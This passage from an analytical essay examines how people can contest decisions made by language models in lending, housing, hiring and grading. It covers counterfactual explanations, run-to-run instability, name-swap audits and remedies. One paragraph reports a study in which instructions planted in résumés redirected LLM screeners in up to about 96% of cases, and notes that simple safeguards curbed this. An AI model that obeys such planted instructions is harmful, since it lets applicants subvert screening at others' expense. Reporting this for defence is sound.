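None of these four studies tested a model released in 2026, so they may understate what the best current models can do. The studies remain relevant to organisations that use older models, such as ICE, whose résumé-screening tool runs on GPT-4.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) covers models released in 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, but they explain refusals made by a separate set of rules rather than their own decisions. The study scored 141,750 explanations by 20 models, using seven rule systems drawn from software access control and from US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid.

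In one case, a family applies for public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone rules the family out. Gemma 4 12B's explanation mentioned only that the assets were too high. This is correct, but if the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar counts an explanation as giving recourse if changing the facts it cites could reverse the refusal without changing what the person is asking for. An explanation that gives a single reason passes this test only if that reason shares a fact with every other sufficient reason for the refusal. The reasons concerning the assets and the home share no facts, so the explanation has to mention both. In six of the seven rule systems, explanations that gave just one of several applicable reasons almost never passed.

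For refusals with several reasons, the five commercial models passed 92–99% of the time, while the open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed 23–70% of the time. The commercial models' average fell to 84% for refusals with four or more independent reasons. Four open models' pass rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99% when they reasoned before answering.

Reasoning had brought no clear benefit in earlier tests where models explained their own predictions. The difference is probably that Arunkumar put the rules in the prompt, where a model can work through them one by one, whereas a model has no written description of its own decision boundary. When Arunkumar withheld the rules from Gemma 4 31B, the model's pass rate fell from 97% to 58%, and for public housing from 100% to 15%. The newest models' high scores are therefore weak evidence that they could explain their own judgments.

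The pass mark is also lenient, because an explanation can pass by citing the right facts even if it recommends the wrong change to them. Arunkumar had 13 models write to the person who had made the request, then applied the exact changes they proposed. Depending on the model, these changes worked for 8% to 56% of the explanations, while 37% to 95% had passed the lenient test. GPT-6 Luna was the only 2026 commercial model among the 13.

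### What a wrong explanation does to a challenge

Suppose the lender in the case of the missing second job uses a language model, and the applicant's record also shows debts of £10,000. When the lender asks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, the model falsely replies that it would have accepted her if she had owed £9,000. She checks her debts, finds the entry correct and has no reason to check her income, where the error is. A false counterfactual may also name the right entry but give too low a figure, so the lender can correct an applicant's record and still refuse her.

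A counterfactual that changes more than necessary can make an applicant drop a challenge she would have won, as can the safety margin in a robust counterfactual. The model might correctly reply that it would have accepted the woman with the second job if she had earned £90,000, owed nothing and spent ten more years with her employer. If the reply also changed her ethnicity, she could not tell whether her ethnicity had counted against her or had merely been changed with the rest.

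The lender can detect a false counterfactual by running the model once on the changed file, but this check doesn't catch one that changes more than necessary. A lender that tests only for validity could therefore send out replies like o3's answer of the largest house, which are true but of very little use to someone looking for an error.

An incomplete explanation causes a different problem. Suppose the housing agency has mixed up a family's file with another family's, so the record lists assets and a home that belong to someone else. The family learns only about the assets and has that entry corrected. The agency runs its rules again and still refuses, because the record still shows the home. The family may then conclude that the original refusal was right.

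Models may make these errors at different rates on real applications. Mayne and colleagues used datasets with two to four entries, and they expect larger files to be harder for models.

### Searching by rerunning the model

If written rules made the decision, the organisation can calculate the reasons and use a language model only to put them into words. When Arunkumar supplied three small models with every reason, they gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. If a language model made the decision itself, the organisation has no such rules to consult, but it can run the model on changed files and see what it decides.

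The simplest approach is to treat the model's counterfactual as a suggestion. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the work in *Mind the Gap*, found that such counterfactuals "need to be individually checked for validity". Randl and colleagues generate several candidates at a high temperature, keep those that change the prediction, and give a formula to estimate how many tries this takes. On average, their method was 16 times faster than SHAP, one of the methods that State and colleagues showed to legal experts.

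Minimal requests on the income data produced a valid counterfactual 36% of the time on average. If each try independently had that chance, seven tries would produce at least one valid counterfactual about 96% of the time. If the chance were 10%, it would take 29 tries to reach 95%. An applicant far from the decision boundary could need many more tries, because the model may suggest too small a change every time.

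Rerunning the model can also trim an excessive counterfactual. For the applicant whose counterfactual was an income of £90,000, no debt and ten more years in her job, the lender can restore the original debt and run the model again. If the model still accepts her, clearing the debt was unnecessary, and the lender can keep the original debt and test her years in the job the same way. If only the income change is needed, the lender can try £60,000, halfway between the refused £30,000 and the accepted £90,000, and keep halving the gap. Seven runs will find the threshold to within £500, provided that a higher income never counts against her.

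To be certain that a counterfactual is minimal, the lender would have to test every changed file, starting with those closest to the original, until the decision changed. Mayne and colleagues could map the whole boundary because their datasets were small, but the experiments on the four open models still took about 20 hours on four high-end processors. A form with twelve entries and ten possible values for each has a trillion combinations. Testing every change to a single entry takes only 108 runs, and testing every change to one or two entries takes 5,454, but the lender could then miss a smaller change spread over three entries. The lender may also need to repeat each run, because identical runs can give different answers. For a covering letter, there is no complete list of possible changes to test.

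A successful search shows that one version of the model, with specific instructions and settings, returned a different decision for the changed file. As with any counterfactual, the applicant still needs her payslips or the relevant rules to show that the original decision was wrong.

The organisation is best placed to run the search because it has the file and the instructions. But if it rents the model from a developer, the developer decides how long the old version stays available. An applicant usually has neither the instructions nor the settings, even when the model is open to the public. The humanities grants are an exception because the lawsuit revealed the instructions. A grant holder could now submit her project description to ChatGPT with and without a disputed phrase, though perhaps not to the version that sorted the grants in 2025.

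If an applicant doesn't know what went wrong, an independent auditor could search for changes that would have reversed the decision. The auditor would have less reason than the lender to stop at a convenient answer. An applicant who already knows that her recorded income is wrong needs a new run on the corrected file rather than an explanation.

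## Whether language-model judgments depend on the input in a stable way

A new run on a corrected file is good evidence only if the correction itself caused the change in the result. A clerk correcting a form can replace £30,000 with £46,000 and leave every other field alone. Suppose instead that the lender's language model reads a clerk's note about the applicant whose second job was missing from her file: "Works at a school and earns £30,000." The corrected note might read, "Works at a school on weekdays and in a pharmacy at weekends, and earns £46,000 in all." This changes the income but also adds a second employer, weekend work and ten more words. If the model now accepts her, any of these changes may be the reason, and another clerk would have worded the correction differently.

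### Edits to words and edits to facts

A written file has no fixed list of variables, so it is unclear what the smallest change to it would be. Counting changed letters or words is a poor measure. Changing £30,000 to £80,000 alters only one character. Deleting "never" from "has never missed a payment" removes one word but reverses the applicant's history. Translating the file into German and back may replace many words without changing any facts. Under such a measure, the minimal counterfactual could be a synonym or a comma, which would give the applicant no grounds to contest a refusal.

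A search is likely to find such edits because there are so many to try. In a 500-word file with ten synonyms for each word, there are 5,000 ways to replace one word and about 12.5 million ways to replace two. If only one in a thousand of the single-word replacements changed the decision, the search would still find five.

An instruction to the model in the input can also change the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open models as résumé screeners and planted such instructions in some résumés. Without safeguards, the instructions succeeded up to about 96% of the time. Marking off the résumé from the rest of the prompt and stating who may change the rules reduced this to below 6%. For an unprotected system, "you would have been shortlisted if your résumé had told the model to shortlist you" may be a valid counterfactual that requires only a very small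 change, but it gives the candidate no grounds for complaint.

An edit can support a challenge only if it changes a fact and the model responds more to facts than to wording. There is fairly good evidence that models respond to facts when the differences are large. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified of two candidates in 96% of pairs, and larger, newer models generally did better. All the models did worse when the résumés were similar. People who contest a rejection often resemble those who narrowly succeeded, so their cases may be among the harder ones to judge.

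A change in the input can also change a model's score without changing its decision. Roy and colleagues wrote a résumé for a software engineer that met every requirement, then removed three required qualifications. The average score MiniMax-M3 gave the résumé over 20 runs fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but when the researchers asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted both versions every time.

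Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, tested whether the word that most influenced a model's answer stayed the same when they edited the text. They found this word by removing each word in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer fell. In four large language models, the most influential word changed in about 2% of texts after they substituted synonyms or translated the text into German and back, and in about 20% after they deleted or shuffled words. It changed less often in larger models, with an average of 15% for those with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 8% for one with 70 billion. These results are encouraging but indirect, because the models were classifying reviews as positive or negative and news stories by topic, and because the most influential word can change while the decision stays the same.

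### Audits that change a name

Researchers often test for discrimination by changing the name on an otherwise identical file. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models real American job postings and pairs of invented candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or White name. Each model, run at a temperature of zero, output "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview for every candidate in 24,024 pairs.

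GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, gave the two candidates different decisions in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). It favoured the candidate with the White name in 953 of these and the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The four later models with no significant gap still each gave the two candidates different decisions in at least 547 pairs.

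These totals are much stronger evidence about a model than about any one candidate. Suppose GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected a woman with a Black name but would have interviewed her under a White one. If the 443 pairs that went the other way reflect chance or the associations of particular names, about as many of the 953 pairs like hers probably do too. That leaves 510, so the probability that race explains her rejection would be only a little over half. Gao and colleagues treated the models' answers at temperature zero as fixed, so they did not measure how often a second run with the same name would have changed the decision.

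Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, made that comparison with 572 CVs in eleven occupations. They tested GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed answers without writing text. Every model rated each CV on seven criteria, and a fixed formula combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The researchers scored the unchanged CVs seven times, then scored versions with one line added at the top that gave either a name or the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin.

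| Model | "Fit" or "not fit" label changed on a new run | Places in the top five changed on a new run | Places in the top five lost after one added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

Adding a name or other personal detail changed the two GPT models' shortlists about as much as, or less than, running the same CVs again. A candidate who dropped off GPT-6 Luna's shortlist after a change of name therefore could not conclude that the name was the cause. JEV's scores varied so little between runs that Ul Haq and colleagues could detect that CVs with Asian names scored 0.11 points out of 100 lower than those with White names.

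Laya always gave the same score to the same CV, yet nearly any added line, including one that identified the candidate as male or White, moved the candidate down by one or two ranks. A system can therefore meet the assumption that the same input gets the same output, but not the assumption that irrelevant differences have no effect.

A single pair with a large score difference can mislead in the same way. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes. But for one résumé with two qualifications missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the protected group, 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The researchers picked this example afterwards from a large number of comparisons, and in another model a name from the protected group scored 23 points higher than the alternative.

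Changing the name also leaves other signs of a person's background in the file. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used 620 résumés without explicit personal fields and kept the candidates' languages the same in every version. Nine open models could still recover ethnicity from the prose at an overall rate of 0.757. If a model rejects a candidate under both names, her ethnicity may still have affected the decision, because the second version may also have revealed it.

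### Why identical files get different answers

Most variation between runs comes from the random draw of each word, including the words of any reasoning. Organisations cannot always turn this randomness off. In the hiring experiment, the GPT-6 models could run only at their default temperature while reasoning was on.

A language model's answers still vary at a temperature of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds the sum to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

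A language model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends partly on other customers' requests. To save time, a provider's computers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software splits up the additions. Horace He explained this in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the main reason for variation is that server load, and therefore batch size, changes unpredictably. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but a customer does not control which batch her request joins.

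Tiny differences can change which word a model chooses when two words are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model chose "know" (49.75%) over "have" (43.91%). On different hardware settings, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the rest of the answer differed. They ran four small models with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, even though the temperature was zero. The two models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same problems.

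A refused applicant could therefore have received a different answer if a different number of people had been using the service at the time, even though nobody chose to add randomness.

### Repeating the same legal, hiring or grading question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions from US federal appeals that had divided the judges two to one. Each question summarised the facts and both parties' best arguments, and the model had to choose which party should win. They asked each question 20 times at a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which runs only at a temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it.

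These figures count every question on which a model's answer varied, so they are higher than the chance that a second run would differ from the first. If a model gives the rarer answer only 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of giving that answer at least once in 20 runs. On many of the questions where GPT-4o and Gemini varied, nearly all the runs agreed. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and all four models are now old.

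The more recent GPT-6 results in hiring show why the form of the decision matters. GPT-6.1 Sol changed fewer than 2% of its labels between runs, but 18.3% of the places on its shortlists. Shortlists are less stable because a place among the best five can change whenever two close competitors swap ranks, while a label changes only if the score crosses a fixed line. The models' coarse ratings also produced many ties at the cut-off.

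In grading, stability ranges from poor to very good. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports five sampled runs of three specially trained models on 291 marking criteria. The models gave the same mark in all five runs on only 36.4% to 49.8% of the criteria, though the typical spread was about a quarter to a third of a mark. *Explain Your Code* (2026) reports on an AI examiner that grades students' answers to questions about their own programs. When the examiner regraded 49 fixed transcripts, the combined grade varied with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. In six sittings the repeated grades differed by 6 to 12 points, because a half-point difference on one answer could move the average into a different band of the score table.

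The most stable results come from a simpler task. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model read what fans had written about an event and estimated how they would rate the experience. It gave the same rating in all three runs for 80.9% of 11,020 texts, and 99.9% of pairs of runs were within one point. A complaint about the price of parking shows fairly plainly how its author felt, whereas the legal questions required a model to weigh two good arguments, and small changes in reasoning could change the answer. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that one model's income predictions were steady except close to its decision boundary. An applicant far from the boundary can expect the same answer nearly every time, but she has less reason to expect a small correction to change it.

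Larger models are steadier in some tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs about twelve times as much to run as GPT-6 Luna, was clearly steadier on the CVs. But in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a model with 30 billion parameters judged pairs of answers slightly less consistently than a related model with 4 billion. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed either model's consistency, which suggests that most of the inconsistency didn't come from random sampling.

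### A new wording, order or version

Organisations often ask a model to compare candidates, and the order of presentation can decide the result. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, all four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to win when it came last. A candidate who came first in a pair and lost could truthfully say that she would have won if the software had swapped the files. This counterfactual changes nothing in her own file, but it gives her a good argument for a new comparison because it exposes a fault in the procedure.

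Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested both new instructions and new versions. In his study, 12 models graded 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English, each at least three times. When he paraphrased the Portuguese marking instructions, the order of the models from strictest to most lenient stayed almost the same. Paraphrasing the English instructions changed the order more, so a model can be lenient under one wording and strict under another that means the same thing. The agreement between the two English orders was 0.56, where 1 means identical, which corresponds to about 12 reversals among the 55 pairs of models.

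Sunkavalli also compared five older models with their successors. In all five cases the average mark shifted by more than chance would explain, and in one it fell by 133 points on a scale of 1,000. If a university moved to that successor between a student's examination and her appeal, re-marking the same essay could give her a much lower mark. She might wrongly conclude that the original mark had been generous. Sunkavalli used the models through a single online service, so some of the change may have come from the service's software.

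Claude Sonnet 4 was one of Sunkavalli's 12 models. Between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, its provider restricted access to it as a "legacy" model, and all 12 test essays he sent were refused. He still had the model's earlier grades but could no longer get new ones. If a lender had relied on that version through the same service, an applicant could not have found out how it would have judged her corrected file.

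New versions of a model can reverse the direction of discrimination. In the name audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no significant gap. An employer that uses a 2026 model to investigate a complaint about a 2023 rejection may therefore find no effect of race, even if the earlier model discriminated.

### What the remedies restore

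The simplest remedy is to keep the version of the system that made the decision, with a full log of the file, instructions, settings and output. This satisfies the assumption that someone can still run it. The log should also include what Roy and colleagues call an assessment record, which contains the screening rules and any permission to depart from them. A reviewer can then distinguish a finding that a candidate lacks a qualification from a manager's decision to waive that requirement.

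If a lender rents its model, keeping the version is harder than keeping the log. Sunkavalli warns that some providers' model names are aliases, so the model behind a name can change. He recommends regularly grading a fixed set of essays to detect such changes. In his tests, a set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. A lender that uses an open model can store its own copy. Even with logs and a fixed version, two runs on the same input can still give different results, and adding or removing a comma can still change the output.

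Reproducible inference addresses disagreement between runs by having the software reuse the same random numbers and do the additions in the same way whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a serving program with such a mode. Yuan and colleagues instead store a model in the usual 16-bit numbers but calculate with 32-bit ones. In their tests, this removed nearly all the variation between hardware settings. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem, but the available methods slow the system down or add work.

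This remedy restores the assumption that the same input gets the same output, so a reviewer can run the corrected note about the second job and get one definite answer. But Laya already gave definite answers, and a single added line still removed up to 23.5% of candidates from its shortlists. If the applicant's note changes from "£30,000" to "£46,000 in all", the reviewer cannot tell, even with a reproducible system, whether the income or the extra words mattered. The reviewer would have to try several wordings of the correction, along with edits that don't change the facts, and see whether only the changes of fact altered the decision.

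Setting the temperature to zero takes less compute but is only a partial substitute. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it reduced the rate at which GPT-4o mini changed its verdict between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8%. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rate fell only from 13.9% to 7.9%, and on one question the model still changed its verdict half the time.

Lenders can also run the model many times on each file, follow the majority decision, and report how the runs split. A majority vote makes most decisions repeatable but leaves the closest ones uncertain. If the model refuses a file in 55% of runs, the majority of 21 runs will refuse it only about 68% of the time. At the prices in the hiring experiment, a hundred runs on one CV would cost about 8 cents with GPT-6 Luna and just under a dollar with GPT-6.1 Sol.

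The reported division may help the applicant more than the vote. If 52 of 100 runs refused her, she knows that her case was close and that even a minor error in her file could have mattered. For grades, *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the repeatability coefficient,

*RC* = 1.96 × √2 × *S_w*,

where *S_w* is the typical standard deviation between runs on the same work. Two runs should differ by no more than *RC* about 95% of the time. With the standard deviation of 1.3 points from the programming examinations, *RC* is 3.6 points. A student who failed by two points would have reason to ask for new grading, and one who failed by ten would normally have none.

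A vote across runs does not remove the effects of wording, because every run uses the same wording, and it does not correct errors that the model makes consistently. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) makes this point about marks in music analysis, where the method with very similar scores from run to run agreed less well with teachers than another method did. In Sunkavalli's study, one or two runs were enough to make a model's marks fairly self-consistent, but even with three runs, the models were less accurate than a second trained human marker on three of the four English essay sets.

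The most thorough remedy restricts the model to extracting facts and lets a written rule make the decision. A model might read a résumé and record whether it shows experience with SQL, and the rule would then reject anyone without it. This restores the assumption that the input consists of values that can be right or wrong, so a candidate can object that the model recorded SQL as absent although her résumé mentions it. Extracting facts also makes it easier to choose a sensible distance measure, because the measure then compares qualifications rather than punctuation.

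The extraction itself can fail. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications and asked the models to mark each one as present, absent or unclear, MiniMax-M3 detected the removal only 26% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87%. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications. An employer using MiniMax-M3 would therefore credit many candidates with qualifications they did not have, and a candidate could be rejected because of mistakes in her rivals' records, which she never sees.

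Extraction can also vary between runs. If a rule requires ten facts and the model reads each one the same way 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all ten the same way only about 82% of the time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) raises a similar concern about grading research, where one changed rating can alter the verdict because every relevant item has to pass. In the hiring experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues, the shortlists changed even though a fixed formula combined the models' ratings, because the ratings themselves were still judgments, such as how well a person's experience suited the job. Extraction works best for plain facts, and an organisation can let applicants correct them before it applies the rule. It helps much less when someone wants to contest a low rating for "seniority" or the tone of a letter.

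### Arbitrariness as a ground to contest

Suppose the lender runs an applicant's correct file through the model ten times, and the model refuses her six times and accepts her four times. She can complain without finding an error or a forbidden feature, because nothing about her explains why her original decision was a refusal. The lender therefore cannot justify treating her worse than someone with an identical file whom the model happened to accept.

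Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare unstable models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a hard child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court permanently removed him from office. People are entitled to a decision that follows from the merits of their case, so his method was objectionable even if the coin happened to pick the parent whom a careful judge would have chosen.

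A language model, unlike a coin, gives reasons, but these can show that a refusal was permissible without explaining why a particular applicant was refused. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had given different weight to the competing arguments. Real judges had also disagreed about these cases, so either outcome was at least defensible. A lender could defend a refusal by citing the model's reasons, but the applicant could answer that the lender would have offered equally good reasons for accepting her if the model had happened to give the opposite answer.

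A more serious difficulty is that human judgments also vary. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had three people from a university physics department mark 1,151 answers with the correct solutions in front of them. Although most questions were worth only one or two marks, all three markers agreed just 76.7% of the time. A student cannot usually overturn a mark by showing that another examiner might have given a higher one. If the law treated variation as sufficient grounds for contesting a model's judgment, the model's users could fairly ask why the same rule doesn't apply to human examiners and recruiters.

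*AutoScreen-FW* (2026) also describes recruiters as inconsistent, but its evidence comes from three language models that stand in for recruiters and disagree on 39% of résumés. This shows how much depends on an employer's choice of model, but is little evidence about people. The physics result also concerns disagreement between different people. An examiner can't forget an answer and mark it afresh twenty times, so human inconsistency mostly stays hidden, while a lender can measure a model's inconsistency in minutes. It is reasonable to expect more of an organisation that can easily discover that its decision was a matter of chance. Training can also bring human markers close together on average. In Sunkavalli's English essays, the average marks of two trained people differed by about 1% of the score range, while the language models' averages were spread over 15% to 33%.

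A lender could also easily evade a right to complain about varying runs by fixing the random numbers, so that the model refuses the applicant every time. Her refusal would still depend on an arbitrary choice, much as it does when a lender picks one of several equally accurate models. Consistent answers can be inaccurate, as with Laya, which never changed its answer but was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The complaint therefore has to be that the applicant's file does not adequately support the decision. Variation between runs is some evidence of this, but a decision can lack support even when every run agrees.

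An applicant who proves that she was refused by chance has not shown that she should have been accepted. If six runs in ten end in refusal, a majority vote across runs probably will too. Accepting everyone whose runs disagree would in effect lower the lender's standard, and an employer with only five interviews to offer could interview her only by turning away someone else. If candidates are equally good, an openly announced lottery might be fairer than pretending that the scores distinguish them.

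The strength of her case depends on how the runs divide. A split of six to four should satisfy Huang and Grote's test for a review, ideally by a person who can look for facts that settle the matter. If 95 runs in 100 accept her and she received one of the five refusals, the lender would need a reason other than its system's output to let the refusal stand. If 95 runs refuse her, the few acceptances are a weak argument for her, and she would do better to look for an error in the file.
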